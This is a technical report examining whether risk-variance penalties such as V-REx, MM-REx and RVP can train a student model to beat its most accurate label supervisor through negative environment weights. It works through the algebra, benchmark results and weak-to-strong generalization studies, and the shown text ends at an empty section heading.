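# Risk variance penalties and training a student beyond its best supervisor

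## What it means to extrapolate beyond a set of supervisors

Many machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, and some of the labels are wrong. The labels can come from crowd workers, domain experts, hand-written rules or other models, which make mistakes at different rates. Here, a *supervisor* is any source of labels, judgements or example outputs, and the *student* is the model trained on what the supervisors supply.

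*Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from named entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text, such as those of people and organisations. Three crowd workers labelled a sentence about an athlete's "World Cup win". Two marked "World Cup" as an organisation, but an expert marked it as "miscellaneous". The third worker agreed with the expert but missed the athlete's first name. A majority vote gets the name right and the World Cup wrong, and a student that fits the vote closely will learn the same mistake.

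The obvious improvement is to give more weight to the more accurate supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) proposes RAVEN, a method that learns how to combine several weak models while it trains the student, and that ends up giving the more accurate ones higher weight. Shifting weight further in that direction eventually gives the best supervisor all of it and the others none. Extrapolation goes past that point by giving a worse supervisor negative weight, which pushes the student away from that supervisor's answers and perhaps toward those of a supervisor more accurate than any in the set.

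### Risks, mixtures and extrapolations

The vocabulary comes from research on a different problem, models that fail when the data change after training. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from several training datasets, each with its own distribution of inputs x and labels y. Each dataset is an *environment*. The *risk* of a model on environment e is its average loss there:

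R_e(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the pairs (x, y) in environment e

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. If each supervisor's labels form one environment, the risk on that environment measures how far the student disagrees with that supervisor, not how often the student is wrong. A student that copies a supervisor perfectly has zero risk on that supervisor's environment but makes all of the supervisor's mistakes.

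A weighted sum can combine the risks from several environments, with weights that add up to one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the sum equals the risk on an ordinary mixture, a dataset that draws 70% of its examples from the first environment and 30% from the second. Weights of 1.5 and -0.5 also add up to one, but no dataset can draw -50% of its examples from an environment. Krueger and colleagues call the corresponding object a quasiprobability distribution, because some outcomes may have negative probability. Weights that sum to one and may be negative are *affine weights*, and a combination is an extrapolation when it falls outside the set of all mixtures.

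Giving the worse supervisor a negative weight can bring the combined answer closer to the truth than either supervisor's answer. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and two supervisors overestimate it, one answering 12 and the other 14. Their plain average is 13. Weights of 0.7 on the better supervisor and 0.3 on the worse one give 12.6, and no mixture without negative weights gets below 12. Weights of 1.5 and -0.5 give 11, and weights of 2 and -1 give 2 × 12 - 14 = 10, which is exactly right. Weights of 3 and -2 go too far and give 8, which is no closer to the truth than the better supervisor's answer. The amount by which the weight on the better supervisor exceeds one is the *overshoot*, α. In this example the combined answer is 12 - 2α, and the right overshoot is 1.

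The same thing happens when the weights apply to risks instead of answers. Suppose the student outputs a single number x, and its risk under each supervisor is the squared distance between x and that supervisor's answer. With weights of 2 and -1, the student minimises 2(x - 12)² - (x - 14)², which expands to x² - 20x + 92 and is lowest at x = 10.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, generalize this by writing each supervisor's answer as the truth plus an error. If the weights add up to one, the combination equals the truth plus the weighted sum of the errors. (If the truth is 10 and the answers are 12 and 14, weights of 1 and -0.5 give 12 - 7 = 5, which removes the error but also half of the truth.) When one supervisor's error is u and the other's is 2u, the smallest error a mixture can have is u, while weights of 2 and -1 cancel the error completely.

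That depends on the two errors pointing the same way. If the second answer were 7 instead of 14, one supervisor would be too high and the other too low. A mixture with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would then give exactly 10, while 2 × 12 - 7 would give 17, much further from 10 than either supervisor's answer. A person who sees only 12 and 14 cannot tell whether the truth is 10, 11 or 13, and so cannot tell whether the errors point the same way. Choosing the weights therefore requires knowing something about the errors beforehand.

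### Why a variance penalty might help

Krueger and colleagues wanted models that withstand larger shifts than any in the training data. One of their tests uses coloured images of handwritten digits. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does, but how much better varies between environments. At test time the link between colour and label is reversed. A model that relies on colour has unequal risks across the training environments, so penalising that inequality pushes it to rely on shape, which predicts the label in every environment.

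*V-REx*, the simple version of the penalty, adds the variance of the risks, multiplied by a strength β, to the training loss. *MM-REx* trains against the worst affine combination of the risks, with a lower limit on each weight. Both can put negative weight on environments where the model already does well, which trains it to do worse there.

The rest of this report considers whether those negative weights can be used to train a student to imitate a hypothetical supervisor who is better than the best one available. By analogy with the coloured digits, the change from a poor supervisor to a good one is a kind of shift, so a method designed for larger shifts than those in training might improve the student further in the same direction.

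*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), which studies V-REx on data with noisy labels, offers some encouragement for this. It hypothesises that memorising wrong labels lowers the risk only in the environment that contains them. That environment's risk then falls below the average, its weight turns negative, and training undoes the memorising. If supervisors make unrelated mistakes, a similar process might remove each supervisor's individual errors from the student.

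But Krueger and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish an environment the model has not yet learned from one with noisy labels, and that it can force equally bad predictions everywhere even when some examples are less noisy than others. This weakness looks serious here because supervisors of unequal accuracy are, more or less by definition, environments with unequal noise. The method may well give the negative weight to the wrong supervisor.

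### Beating a supervisor without extrapolation

A student can also pass its supervisor with no negative weights at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this the subject of a whole line of research. Their worry was that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they studied a stand-in for it with a small model in the place of the human. They finetuned the small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and finetuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

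(student - supervisor) / (ceiling - supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Across 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the supervisor's labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's own summary, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Recovery was lower on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies people prefer. Plain finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap there.

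Each of these runs had only one supervisor, so there was nothing to extrapolate from. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already has a good representation of the task from pretraining, and the weak labels only need to bring it out. The student gains because it fails to copy its supervisor faithfully. They point out that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a recovery of zero. On the reward-modelling task, when the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

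These results are now three years old. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the same problem with much smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. It is less clear how well such methods transfer, since one of the agents' best ideas gained only half a point on a production model, which is within the noise. The supervisor was again a single weak model. So if a student trained with negative weights passes its best supervisor, that alone is poor evidence that the weights were responsible, because the student might have passed without them.

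In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh Radhakrishnan contrasts this approach with scalable oversight, which tries to make the supervisor itself stronger, for instance by letting models criticise each other's answers. Extrapolation resembles both, because it combines the available supervisors into one that is, in theory, better, and the student then learns from it.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

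With one supervisor, "better than the labels" and "better than the supervisor" mean the same thing. With several they come apart. Li and Cai distinguish three benchmarks for a student and prove that reaching one does not imply reaching another:

- beating the combined labels it trained on;
- beating the best single supervisor;
- matching a student trained on correct labels.

The theory covers squared loss and students whose predictions are linear in the labels. In the simplest case, the student fits its labels by least squares on fixed features. Its error is the error it would have had with correct labels, plus the part of the labels' error that its features can express. The rest of the labels' error does not affect the student.

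An example with invented numbers shows how the goals differ. The two supervisors from before have errors of 2 and 4 on every example, so the better one has a squared error of 4.

| Weights | Error of combined labels | Error of student on correct labels | Error of this student | Goals it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 6 | beats the combined labels |
| 0.5 and 0.5, poorer features | 9 | 5 | 5 | beats the combined labels, matches correct-label training |
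| 2 and -1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | beats the best supervisor, matches correct-label training |

In the top row, the student improves on its labels by a third but is still less accurate than the better supervisor. In the middle row, the student has learned all that its features allow and is also worse than the better supervisor. No choice of weights could change that, because a student with these features has an error of at least 5 whatever labels it trains on, and the better supervisor's error is only 4. The bottom row shows the result that extrapolation is meant to achieve. The student there doesn't beat its own labels, because the weights have already made them perfect, so it would count as a failure in an experiment that reports only how much students gain over their labels.

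Burns and colleagues' measure is zero when the student only matches its supervisor and one when it matches a model trained on correct labels. The field aims for one. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike describes the aim as drawing out the strong model's abilities as if it had been trained on correct labels, but concedes that using such a student on tasks nobody can check involves a "leap of faith on generalization". For extrapolation, the most important goal is the intermediate one of beating the best single supervisor, because if the student doesn't, simply choosing that supervisor would have done at least as well.

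### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody seems to have published a test of V-REx that treats supervisors as environments. Eight searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found none. The searches did not cover variance penalties in reward modelling or work on how losses vary between annotators, and either area could include such a test.

Some methods train a student past its teacher by other means. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, has the student follow the direction from a weaker model to a stronger one instead of imitating either.

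The closest precedent involving supervisors is Zhang and colleagues' work on named entity recognition. They treat each of 47 crowd workers as a separate domain, much as one would for V-REx, and the model learns a vector that represents how each worker labels. Predicting an expert's labels requires a vector for the expert too. They have no expert labels to learn it from, so they use the plain average of all the workers' vectors, reasoning that an expert should agree with the consensus. This is interpolation between learned vectors, whereas V-REx would work on risks.

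Averaging improves the student's score on F1, a measure that balances missed names against false ones. The averaged "expert" scores 77.95, compared with 75.28 for a student trained on the majority vote. Training on expert labels for every sentence gives 89.52, so averaging closes less than a fifth of the gap. Adding expert labels for just 1% of the data, and learning the expert's vector from those, raises the score to 80.97, a larger gain than averaging made over the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues did not try placing the expert outside the range of the workers, beyond the good ones and further from the bad ones.

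## Computing the variance penalty and its negative weights

With V-REx and MM-REx, the user chooses how far to extrapolate, but the risks determine the direction, with lower-risk environments getting lower weights. Using these methods on supervisors requires knowing when a weight turns negative and on which environment. The formulas in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* are short enough to work this out by hand.

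### The worst-case objective

MM-REx is the easier place to start because its weights are in plain sight. Suppose there are m environments with risks R_1 to R_m, and environment e has weight λ_e. Training minimises the largest value that the weighted sum of risks can reach:

MM-REx = maximum of λ_1 R_1 + … + λ_m R_m, where the weights sum to one and each is at least λ_min

Every environment must get at least λ_min, which uses up mλ_min of the total. The sum is largest when the remaining 1 - mλ_min all goes to the environment with the highest risk. The maximum therefore has a closed form:

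MM-REx = (1 - mλ_min) × highest risk + λ_min × sum of all risks

With λ_min = 1/m, the objective is the ordinary average of the risks. With λ_min = 0, only the highest risk counts, and the method reduces to the older group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model for the worst mixture of its training environments. Below zero, every environment except the worst gets negative weight. For two environments and λ_min = -1, the weights are 2 and -1. If the risks are 0.3 and 0.2, the objective is 2 × 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.4, which is higher than either risk. As λ_min falls further, the objective grows without limit for any model whose risks differ, so in the limit it stays finite only for models with exactly equal risks.

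### Where V-REx hides its negative weights

The V-REx objective contains no weights at all:

V-REx = R_1 + … + R_m + β × variance of the risks

They appear only in the gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Write R̄ for the mean risk, and take the variance as the mean squared deviation from it, (1/m) × the sum of (R_e - R̄)². When R_e rises slightly, the variance changes at the rate (2/m)(R_e - R̄). (R̄ rises too, but this has no net effect, because deviations from a mean sum to zero.) The plain sum of risks adds 1 for each environment, so the gradient of the whole objective is

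sum over e of [1 + (2β/m)(R_e - R̄)] × gradient of R_e

The square bracket is the weight on environment e. It exceeds 1 when the environment's risk is above the mean, and it turns negative once R_e lies more than m/(2β) below the mean. The brackets always sum to m, so dividing each by m gives affine weights. Some values for two environments:

| Risks | β | Distance below the mean at which a weight turns negative | Affine weights |
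|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 0 | never | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 20 | 0.050 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 60 | 0.017 | -1 and 2 |
| 0.24 and 0.26 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

The bottom row has the same β as the row above it but no negative weight, because the risks are closer together. A run can therefore start with negative weights and end without any. If all the weights are positive when training converges, the model has stopped where the gradient of an ordinary mixture is also zero, so training on a well-chosen mixture could in principle have reached the same point. If one of the two weights is still negative, a small change to the model could lower both risks, but the penalty prevents it because the lower risk would fall faster and widen the gap. Recording the weights during training takes almost no extra computation and shows whether the method extrapolated.

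MM-REx, by contrast, keeps its weights at -1 and 2 however small the gap between the risks becomes, and swaps them when the other environment becomes the worse one. With two environments, it in effect penalises the absolute difference between the risks, whereas V-REx penalises the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suggest that its smoother gradient may be why.

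It is easy to get β wrong by a large factor. Some papers add the penalty to the mean of the risks instead of their sum. The threshold then becomes 1/(2β), so the same β is m times as strong, or ten times with ten supervisors. Some software also divides by m - 1 when it computes a variance, which doubles the penalty with two environments. The threshold is in the units of the loss, so a β that suits one loss function is a poor guide to the right β for another. In one search over settings, Krueger and colleagues drew β from between a hundred and a million. By the formula above, with two environments, a weight would turn negative once a risk fell between 0.01 and 0.000001 below the mean, depending on β, so in practice almost any gap would be enough.

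### Using the standard deviation instead

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx does not follow from the argument about extrapolation that motivates MM-REx. They make a small change that repairs the link, replacing the variance with its square root:

RVP = mean risk + κ × standard deviation of the risks

If each weight changes from 1/m to 1/m + d_e, and the changes sum to zero, the weighted sum of the risks exceeds their mean by the sum of d_e (R_e - R̄). When the square root of the sum of the squared changes is limited, this excess is largest if the changes are proportional to the deviations R_e - R̄, and its maximum is proportional to the standard deviation of the risks. The objective is therefore the worst case over all affine weights within a certain distance of equal weighting. Xie and colleagues show that for any given model and data, some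 κ reproduces the value of MM-REx. With two environments, the two methods are equivalent.

The weight on environment e is now (1 + κz_e)/m, where z_e is the number of standard deviations by which its risk exceeds the mean. The weight is negative when the risk is more than 1/κ standard deviations below the mean, whatever the units of the loss. With two environments, z_e is -1 for one and 1 for the other, so κ = 3 gives weights of -1 and 2 for any nonzero gap between their risks. The drawback is that RVP, like MM-REx, keeps its negative weights until the risks are equal, at which point the weights jump.

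RVP also comes with a rule for choosing κ. If the training environments are a random sample of all possible environments, κ = 1.96/√m makes the objective an upper bound on the average risk over all of them, with about 97.5% confidence. For three environments this gives κ = 1.13. If the three risks are evenly spaced, the weights are -0.13, 0.33 and 0.80, so even this statistical rule extrapolates slightly. However, the rule relies on a large-sample approximation, and three environments are too few for that. It also assumes random sampling, which a handful of supervisors chosen for their availability would not satisfy.

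### Why a model might need to do worse on the easiest environment

Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test, shows why it can be a good idea to make a model worse on one of its training environments. The test comes from the paper that introduced Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), an earlier method. It puts the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flips a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and colour predicts the label for 80% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% at test time.

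| Environment | Error of a model that uses only colour | Error of a model that uses only shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 90% of the time | 10% | 25% |
| Training, colour right 80% of the time | 20% | 25% |
| Test, colour right 10% of the time | 90% | 25% |

In any mixture of the two training environments, colour is right at least 80% of the time. But weights of 8 and -7 produce the test environment exactly, where colour is right 8 × 80% - 7 × 90% = 10% of the time. The risks extrapolate in the same way, because a risk is an average over the data. In the test environment, the colour model's risk is 8 × 20% - 7 × 10% = 90%, and the shape model's is 8 × 25% - 7 × 25% = 25%.

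Krueger and colleagues call the risk as a function of the data distribution the *risk plane*, and the penalty flattens it. With two environments, the plane is a line whose slope is the difference between the two risks. If the risks are equal, the line is flat, and the model does equally well however far the shift from one environment to the other continues.

To get there, the model has to stop using colour, which raises its error on the easier training environment from 10% to 25%. Krueger and colleagues plot the risks at several penalty strengths. A strength of 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk on the two training environments, so group DRO would have selected that model. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made performance more consistent across environments, including ones outside the training range.

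The weights 8 and -7 happen to describe a dataset that could exist. At 9 and -8, colour would never match the label, and at 10 and -9 it would match -10% of the time. Any weights more extreme than 9 and -8 describe only a quasiprobability distribution, which allows negative probabilities that no real dataset can have. The weighted risk is still easy to compute, but it may no longer be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) even when each separate risk is, so guarantees about finding the best model may be lost.

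If the loss is never negative, neither objective can decrease without limit, because V-REx cannot fall below zero and MM-REx with a negative λ_min cannot fall below the highest risk. An objective with a weight of -1 on some environment, fixed in advance, would not guarantee a lower bound.

### The results of 2020

Krueger and colleagues reported these accuracies on Colored MNIST:

| Method | Training | Test |
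|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Greyscale oracle | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The greyscale oracle is a model that gets no colour information. Ordinary training does far worse than guessing because the model learns to rely on colour, and the test reverses the link between colour and label. Group DRO is hardly better, as expected, because it covers only mixtures. The three penalty methods come close to the oracle, but they differ from each other by about as much as results vary between runs.

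Some of these scores depend on tuning on the test set, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. They reused the settings from the original IRM experiments and changed only the penalty. In real use the test environment is unknown, so nobody could tune this way, and the settings matter a lot. In three harder variants of the task, where other features of the images also shifted, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of shift. At one severe level in each variant, V-REx beat guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials, while IRM never did.

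The timing of the penalty was critical. Training worked best with a weak penalty for about 100 passes through the data, followed by a sharp increase. If the penalty is strong from the start, before the model has learned anything useful, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to give the same answer to every input. If the increase comes too late, the model may have memorised the training data, which drives all the risks toward zero and leaves no differences to penalise. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when the model begins to overfit, but they noticed this pattern on Colored MNIST and did not test it on another task.

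Equal risks alone don't make a model learn the task, either. Xie and colleagues trained models to keep both risks at the same level, then changed that level, without any pressure to make the risks low. The models did about as well when shape carried no information as when it did, so they had evidently ignored shape. They followed colour at one stage of training and predicted the opposite of what it suggested at a later stage. In the V-REx objective, the plain sum of risks provides the missing pressure to learn the task.

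### Variance penalties on wider benchmarks

On more realistic data, the advantage mostly disappears. DomainBed is a suite of tests in which a model trains on several environments and then faces another, with settings chosen only from the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built it in 2020, found that no method reliably beat ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on four of its datasets:

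| Dataset | Ordinary training | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 67.5% | 66.7% |

The Colored MNIST row is not directly comparable with the earlier scores, because DomainBed tests on each environment in turn and averages the results. Still, the gap has shrunk from more than 50 points to 0.1.

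Xie and colleagues found that RVP with κ = 1.13 improved accuracy on the worst PACS environment only slightly, by 0.3 to 1.4 points over ordinary training, and gave mixed results on VLCS. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.5 and 2.5 points. Each score was the best the model reached during training, and selecting it again requires looking at the test data. Raising the strength of the V-REx penalty from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy in all four PACS tests, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

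More recent papers often repeat old numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages over five datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.9% for V-REx, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives the same figures for PACS and VLCS and credits them to the 2021 DomainBed paper. The 1.4-point gap between V-REx and ordinary training comes almost entirely from one dataset, where V-REx scores 33.6% and ordinary training scores 40.9%. On the other four, V-REx averages 69.0% and ordinary training 68.9%.

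V-REx is now used mainly as a standard baseline. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes it among five methods in 540 new DomainBed runs, which are meant to study how to choose between saved versions of a model rather than to find the best method. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognising emotions from phones and wearable devices, includes it as an alternative to IRM.

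*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) applies both forms of extrapolation to a version of the IRM penalty instead of to the risks. IRM is a method for learning features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Its practical version penalises the slope of each environment's risk with respect to the classifier's scale. Penalising the variance of this quantity across environments raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for plain IRM and 76.7% for ordinary training.

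They also report that the worst-case form did better in a model with ten parameters, where it cut the error in the causal weights by 72% in one setting, while the variance form (V-REx) was more reliable in a large image network. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to the maximum in the worst-case objective, which makes the gradient jump each time the worst environment changes. These changes can be frequent and abrupt during training. A large student would probably have the same problem, so V-REx looks like the better first choice.

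*RVPO* (2026), from Apple, applies a variance penalty to language model training, with several reward objectives in place of environments. In tests on medical questions with a seven-billion-parameter model, performance went up and down as the penalty grew stronger. There was only one run at each strength, so some of this variation may be noise, but it fits the sensitivity to settings that others had found on images.

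### When equal risks lead to the right answer

Krueger and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, equalising risks makes a model learn the *causal mechanism*, the rule by which the label actually depends on the inputs. Both theorems concern the model with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal.

One theorem covers linear systems with normally distributed noise and squared loss. Its environments are *interventions*, experiments that set a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. If there are three different interventions on each input, a model with equal risk in all environments must have the causal coefficient on every input. If the coefficient on an input were wrong, the model's risk when an experimenter set that input to x would be a quadratic function of x. That quadratic can equal the risk without the intervention at no more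 than two values of x, so a third value would make the risks unequal. The theorem therefore needs many environments, thirty for a model with ten inputs.

The other theorem allows any causal system and any model, provided that the loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many. The proof uses the fact that any model other than the true mechanism must differ from it at some input, and will do worse in the environment that always presents that input. Krueger and colleagues say they intend this result only as insight into why the method works.

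Both theorems share three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism that produces the label never changes.
- The irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect model because the label is partly random, is the same for every input.

The assumption about irreducible error is the most important one here, and supervisors of unequal accuracy violate it directly. If some inputs had noisier labels than others, an environment with more of those inputs would have a higher risk even under the true mechanism. The right model would then have unequal risks across environments, and the method would reject it.

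Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that all methods of this kind need environments that vary the misleading features but preserve the real mechanism, and that no method can guarantee anything without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Choosing which environments to collect is therefore as important as choosing the penalty.

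### What happens when the noise is unequal

Krueger and colleagues tested the case of unequal noise and found that their method did badly. Their tasks involve a label Y with a cause X_1 and an effect X_2. With all the coefficients set to one for simplicity, the system is

Y = X_1 + noise in the label

X_2 = Y + noise in the effect

The model predicts Y as aX_1 + bX_2. If v_1 is the variance of X_1, v_Y the variance of the label noise and v_2 the variance of the noise in the effect, the risk under squared loss is

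(a + b - 1)² v_1 + (1 - b)² v_Y + b² v_2

If only v_2 differs between environments, the risks can be equal only if b = 0, and the lowest risk then comes from a = 1. This is the causal model, which predicts the label from its cause. If only v_Y differs, equal risks require b = 1, and the lowest risk then comes from a = 0. This model predicts the label only from its effect, so the penalty equalizes the risks as designed but selects the wrong model.

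The experimental results agree with the algebra. On one task with unequal label noise, the squared error in the weight on the effect was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for IRM. On the matching task, where the noise in the effect was unequal instead, the errors were 0.008 and 0.001, respectively.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for each environment's noise by subtracting the variance of the label from its risk. This did not solve the problem, and it ruined the results on tasks where the method had worked before. One likely reason is that the variance of the label includes the part that the inputs can predict. In the example above, the causal model has a risk of v_Y and the label has a variance of v_1 + v_Y, so the corrected risk is -v_1, which differs between environments whenever the spread of the inputs does. Correcting for the noise would require knowing it separately from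 everything else that makes the labels vary in each environment.

The same confusion between difficulty and noise arises in later work. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Total Variation Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that existing penalties depend only on each environment's average and so miss hard or rare examples within it. Giving more weight to all high-loss examples would let a noisy environment dominate, because it has many of them. Their method therefore raises the weight of hard examples only relative to others in the same environment, and keeps the environments' own weights equal. It still cannot distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones within an environment.

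The most detailed recent theory of what V-REx does to a misleading feature comes from Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. Let s measure how much the model relies on the feature. Under squared loss, the risk on environment e is

R_e = L_e - c_e s + q_e s²/2

Here L_e is the risk of a model that ignores the feature, c_e measures how well the feature predicts the label, and q_e measures its spread. In their simple network, s is the product of two parameters. If L_e is the same everywhere, the differences between the risks are roughly proportional to s when s is small, so their variance is proportional to s², which is of fourth order in the parameters. Such a penalty is very weak near zero. It shrinks the model's reliance on the feature but never removes it at any finite strength. In an idealised version of the model, what remains is

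s = (a - μ) / (q + λγ)

where a is how well the feature predicts the label overall, μ is the strength of a general penalty on large parameters, q is the average spread, λ is the strength of the variance-like penalty and γ is how much the feature's usefulness varies between environments. If a - μ, q and γ all equal one, a strength of 9 leaves 10% of the reliance that an unpenalised model would have, and a strength of 99 leaves 1%. Some other penalties, such as one that matches the average features across environments, can remove the feature completely at a finite strength.

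Experiments on small neural networks showed the same gradual decline for V-REx. In these experiments, the penalties began to damage useful features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because chance differences between small samples look like real differences between environments. The same would likely happen with only a few hundred labels from each supervisor.

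The gradual decline depends on L_e being the same in every environment. This is again an assumption about noise, because L_e includes the label noise. When L_e differs between environments, the variance of the risks contains an extra term, -2s times the covariance between L_e and c_e. For small s, this term outweighs the one in s². If the feature is more useful in environments with higher L_e, relying on it lowers the highest risks the most and brings the risks closer together. The penalty then pushes the model toward the misleading feature.

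## Checking which way the penalty points when supervisors differ in accuracy

V-REx and MM-REx always put their negative weights on environments with low risk. A student that gives the right answers has the lowest risk against the most accurate supervisor, because that supervisor agrees with it most often. The penalty therefore pushes such a student away from the best supervisor and toward the worst, the opposite of what extrapolation is meant to do here. A simple model shows how strong this effect is, when it begins and what would correct it.

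### Supervisors who flip labels at random

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and supervisor e gives the wrong one at random with probability ρ_e. The student is wrong on a fraction r of the questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The supervisor alone is wrong on a fraction (1 - r)ρ_e of the questions, and the student alone on r(1 - ρ_e). Adding these gives the risk:

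R_e = ρ_e + (1 - 2ρ_e)r

For three supervisors with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the risks are:

| True error of the student | Risk, 10% supervisor | Risk, 20% supervisor | Risk, 30% supervisor | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% | 0.0043 |
| 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 0.0017 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The perfectly truthful student has the largest variance in the table, and a student that answers by coin toss has zero variance. In general, the variance of the risks is (1 - 2r)² times the variance of the supervisors' error rates, where r is the student's rate of random mistakes, so the variance shrinks as r rises from 0 to chance level at 1/2.

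This depends on the labels being categories. Suppose the supervisors estimate a number, and supervisor e adds noise with mean zero and variance v_e. Under squared loss, the student's risk on supervisor e's labels is its squared error against the true value plus v_e. If all the supervisors answer the same questions, the student cannot change the differences between the risks, so the penalty has no effect on training, at least until the student starts to memorise the noise. Random flips of categorical labels are different because they pull the average label toward the middle, and a less accurate supervisor's flips pull it further.

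### The imaginary supervisor behind the weights

Now combine the risks with affine weights λ_e. Because the weights sum to one, the result has the same form as before:

weighted sum of risks = ρ_λ + (1 - 2ρ_λ)r, where ρ_λ is the weighted sum of the error rates

Training on the combination is therefore like training on the labels of an imaginary supervisor with error rate ρ_λ, so ρ_λ gives a quick check on any set of weights. If ρ_λ is zero, the combined risk equals the student's true error, as it would with clean labels. If ρ_λ is above 50%, the coefficient of r is negative, and the student can lower the combined risk by making more mistakes.

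For V-REx, the weights come from the gradient formula in the previous section, 1 + (2β/m)(R_e - R̄). At the truthful student, each R_e is simply ρ_e. With error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and β = 30, the weights are -1, 1 and 3. Dividing by 3 gives affine weights of -1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the imaginary supervisor's error rate is

-1/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 20% + 1 × 30% = 33.3%

V-REx has indeed extrapolated beyond the available supervisors, but to one that is worse than the worst of them. The general formula at the truthful student is

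ρ_λ = mean of the ρ_e + (2β/m) × variance of the ρ_e

The second term is never negative, so no choice of β moves the student toward a supervisor better than the average one. For a student that makes random mistakes, this term is multiplied by 1 - 2r, which is positive as long as the student does better than chance. The penalty therefore points the wrong way throughout training, not only at the end.

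The penalty strengths in common use would make this severe. *Understanding Domain Generalization* notes that the better-performing models tend to use a strength above 100, in a version of V-REx that adds the penalty to the mean risk. At exactly 100, the imaginary supervisor in this example would have an "error rate" of 153%. (Those models trained on other losses, so the number is only a rough guide.)

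MM-REx makes the same choice more openly. Take two supervisors with error rates of 10% and 30%, and a minimum weight of -0.5. The set of allowed weights includes 1.5 on the better supervisor and -0.5 on the worse one, which gives

1.5 × 10% - 0.5 × 30% = 0%

The set therefore includes a perfect supervisor. But MM-REx trains against whichever combination has the highest risk, and for any student better than chance, that is the combination with the highest ρ_λ. The maximum occurs at weights of -0.5 and 1.5, which correspond to an imaginary supervisor that is wrong 40% of the time.

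Even so, a student that makes only random mistakes gains from making fewer, because the objective is 0.4 + 0.2r. The reward for accuracy is much weaker than with equal weights, where the coefficient of r is 0.6. With a minimum weight below -1, the imaginary supervisor would be wrong more than half the time, and a student that guessed would score better than a truthful one.

None of this is a flaw in MM-REx as a worst-case method. When the environments are supervisors, conditions harder than those in training are labels with more mistakes.

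### How mistakes can lower the objective

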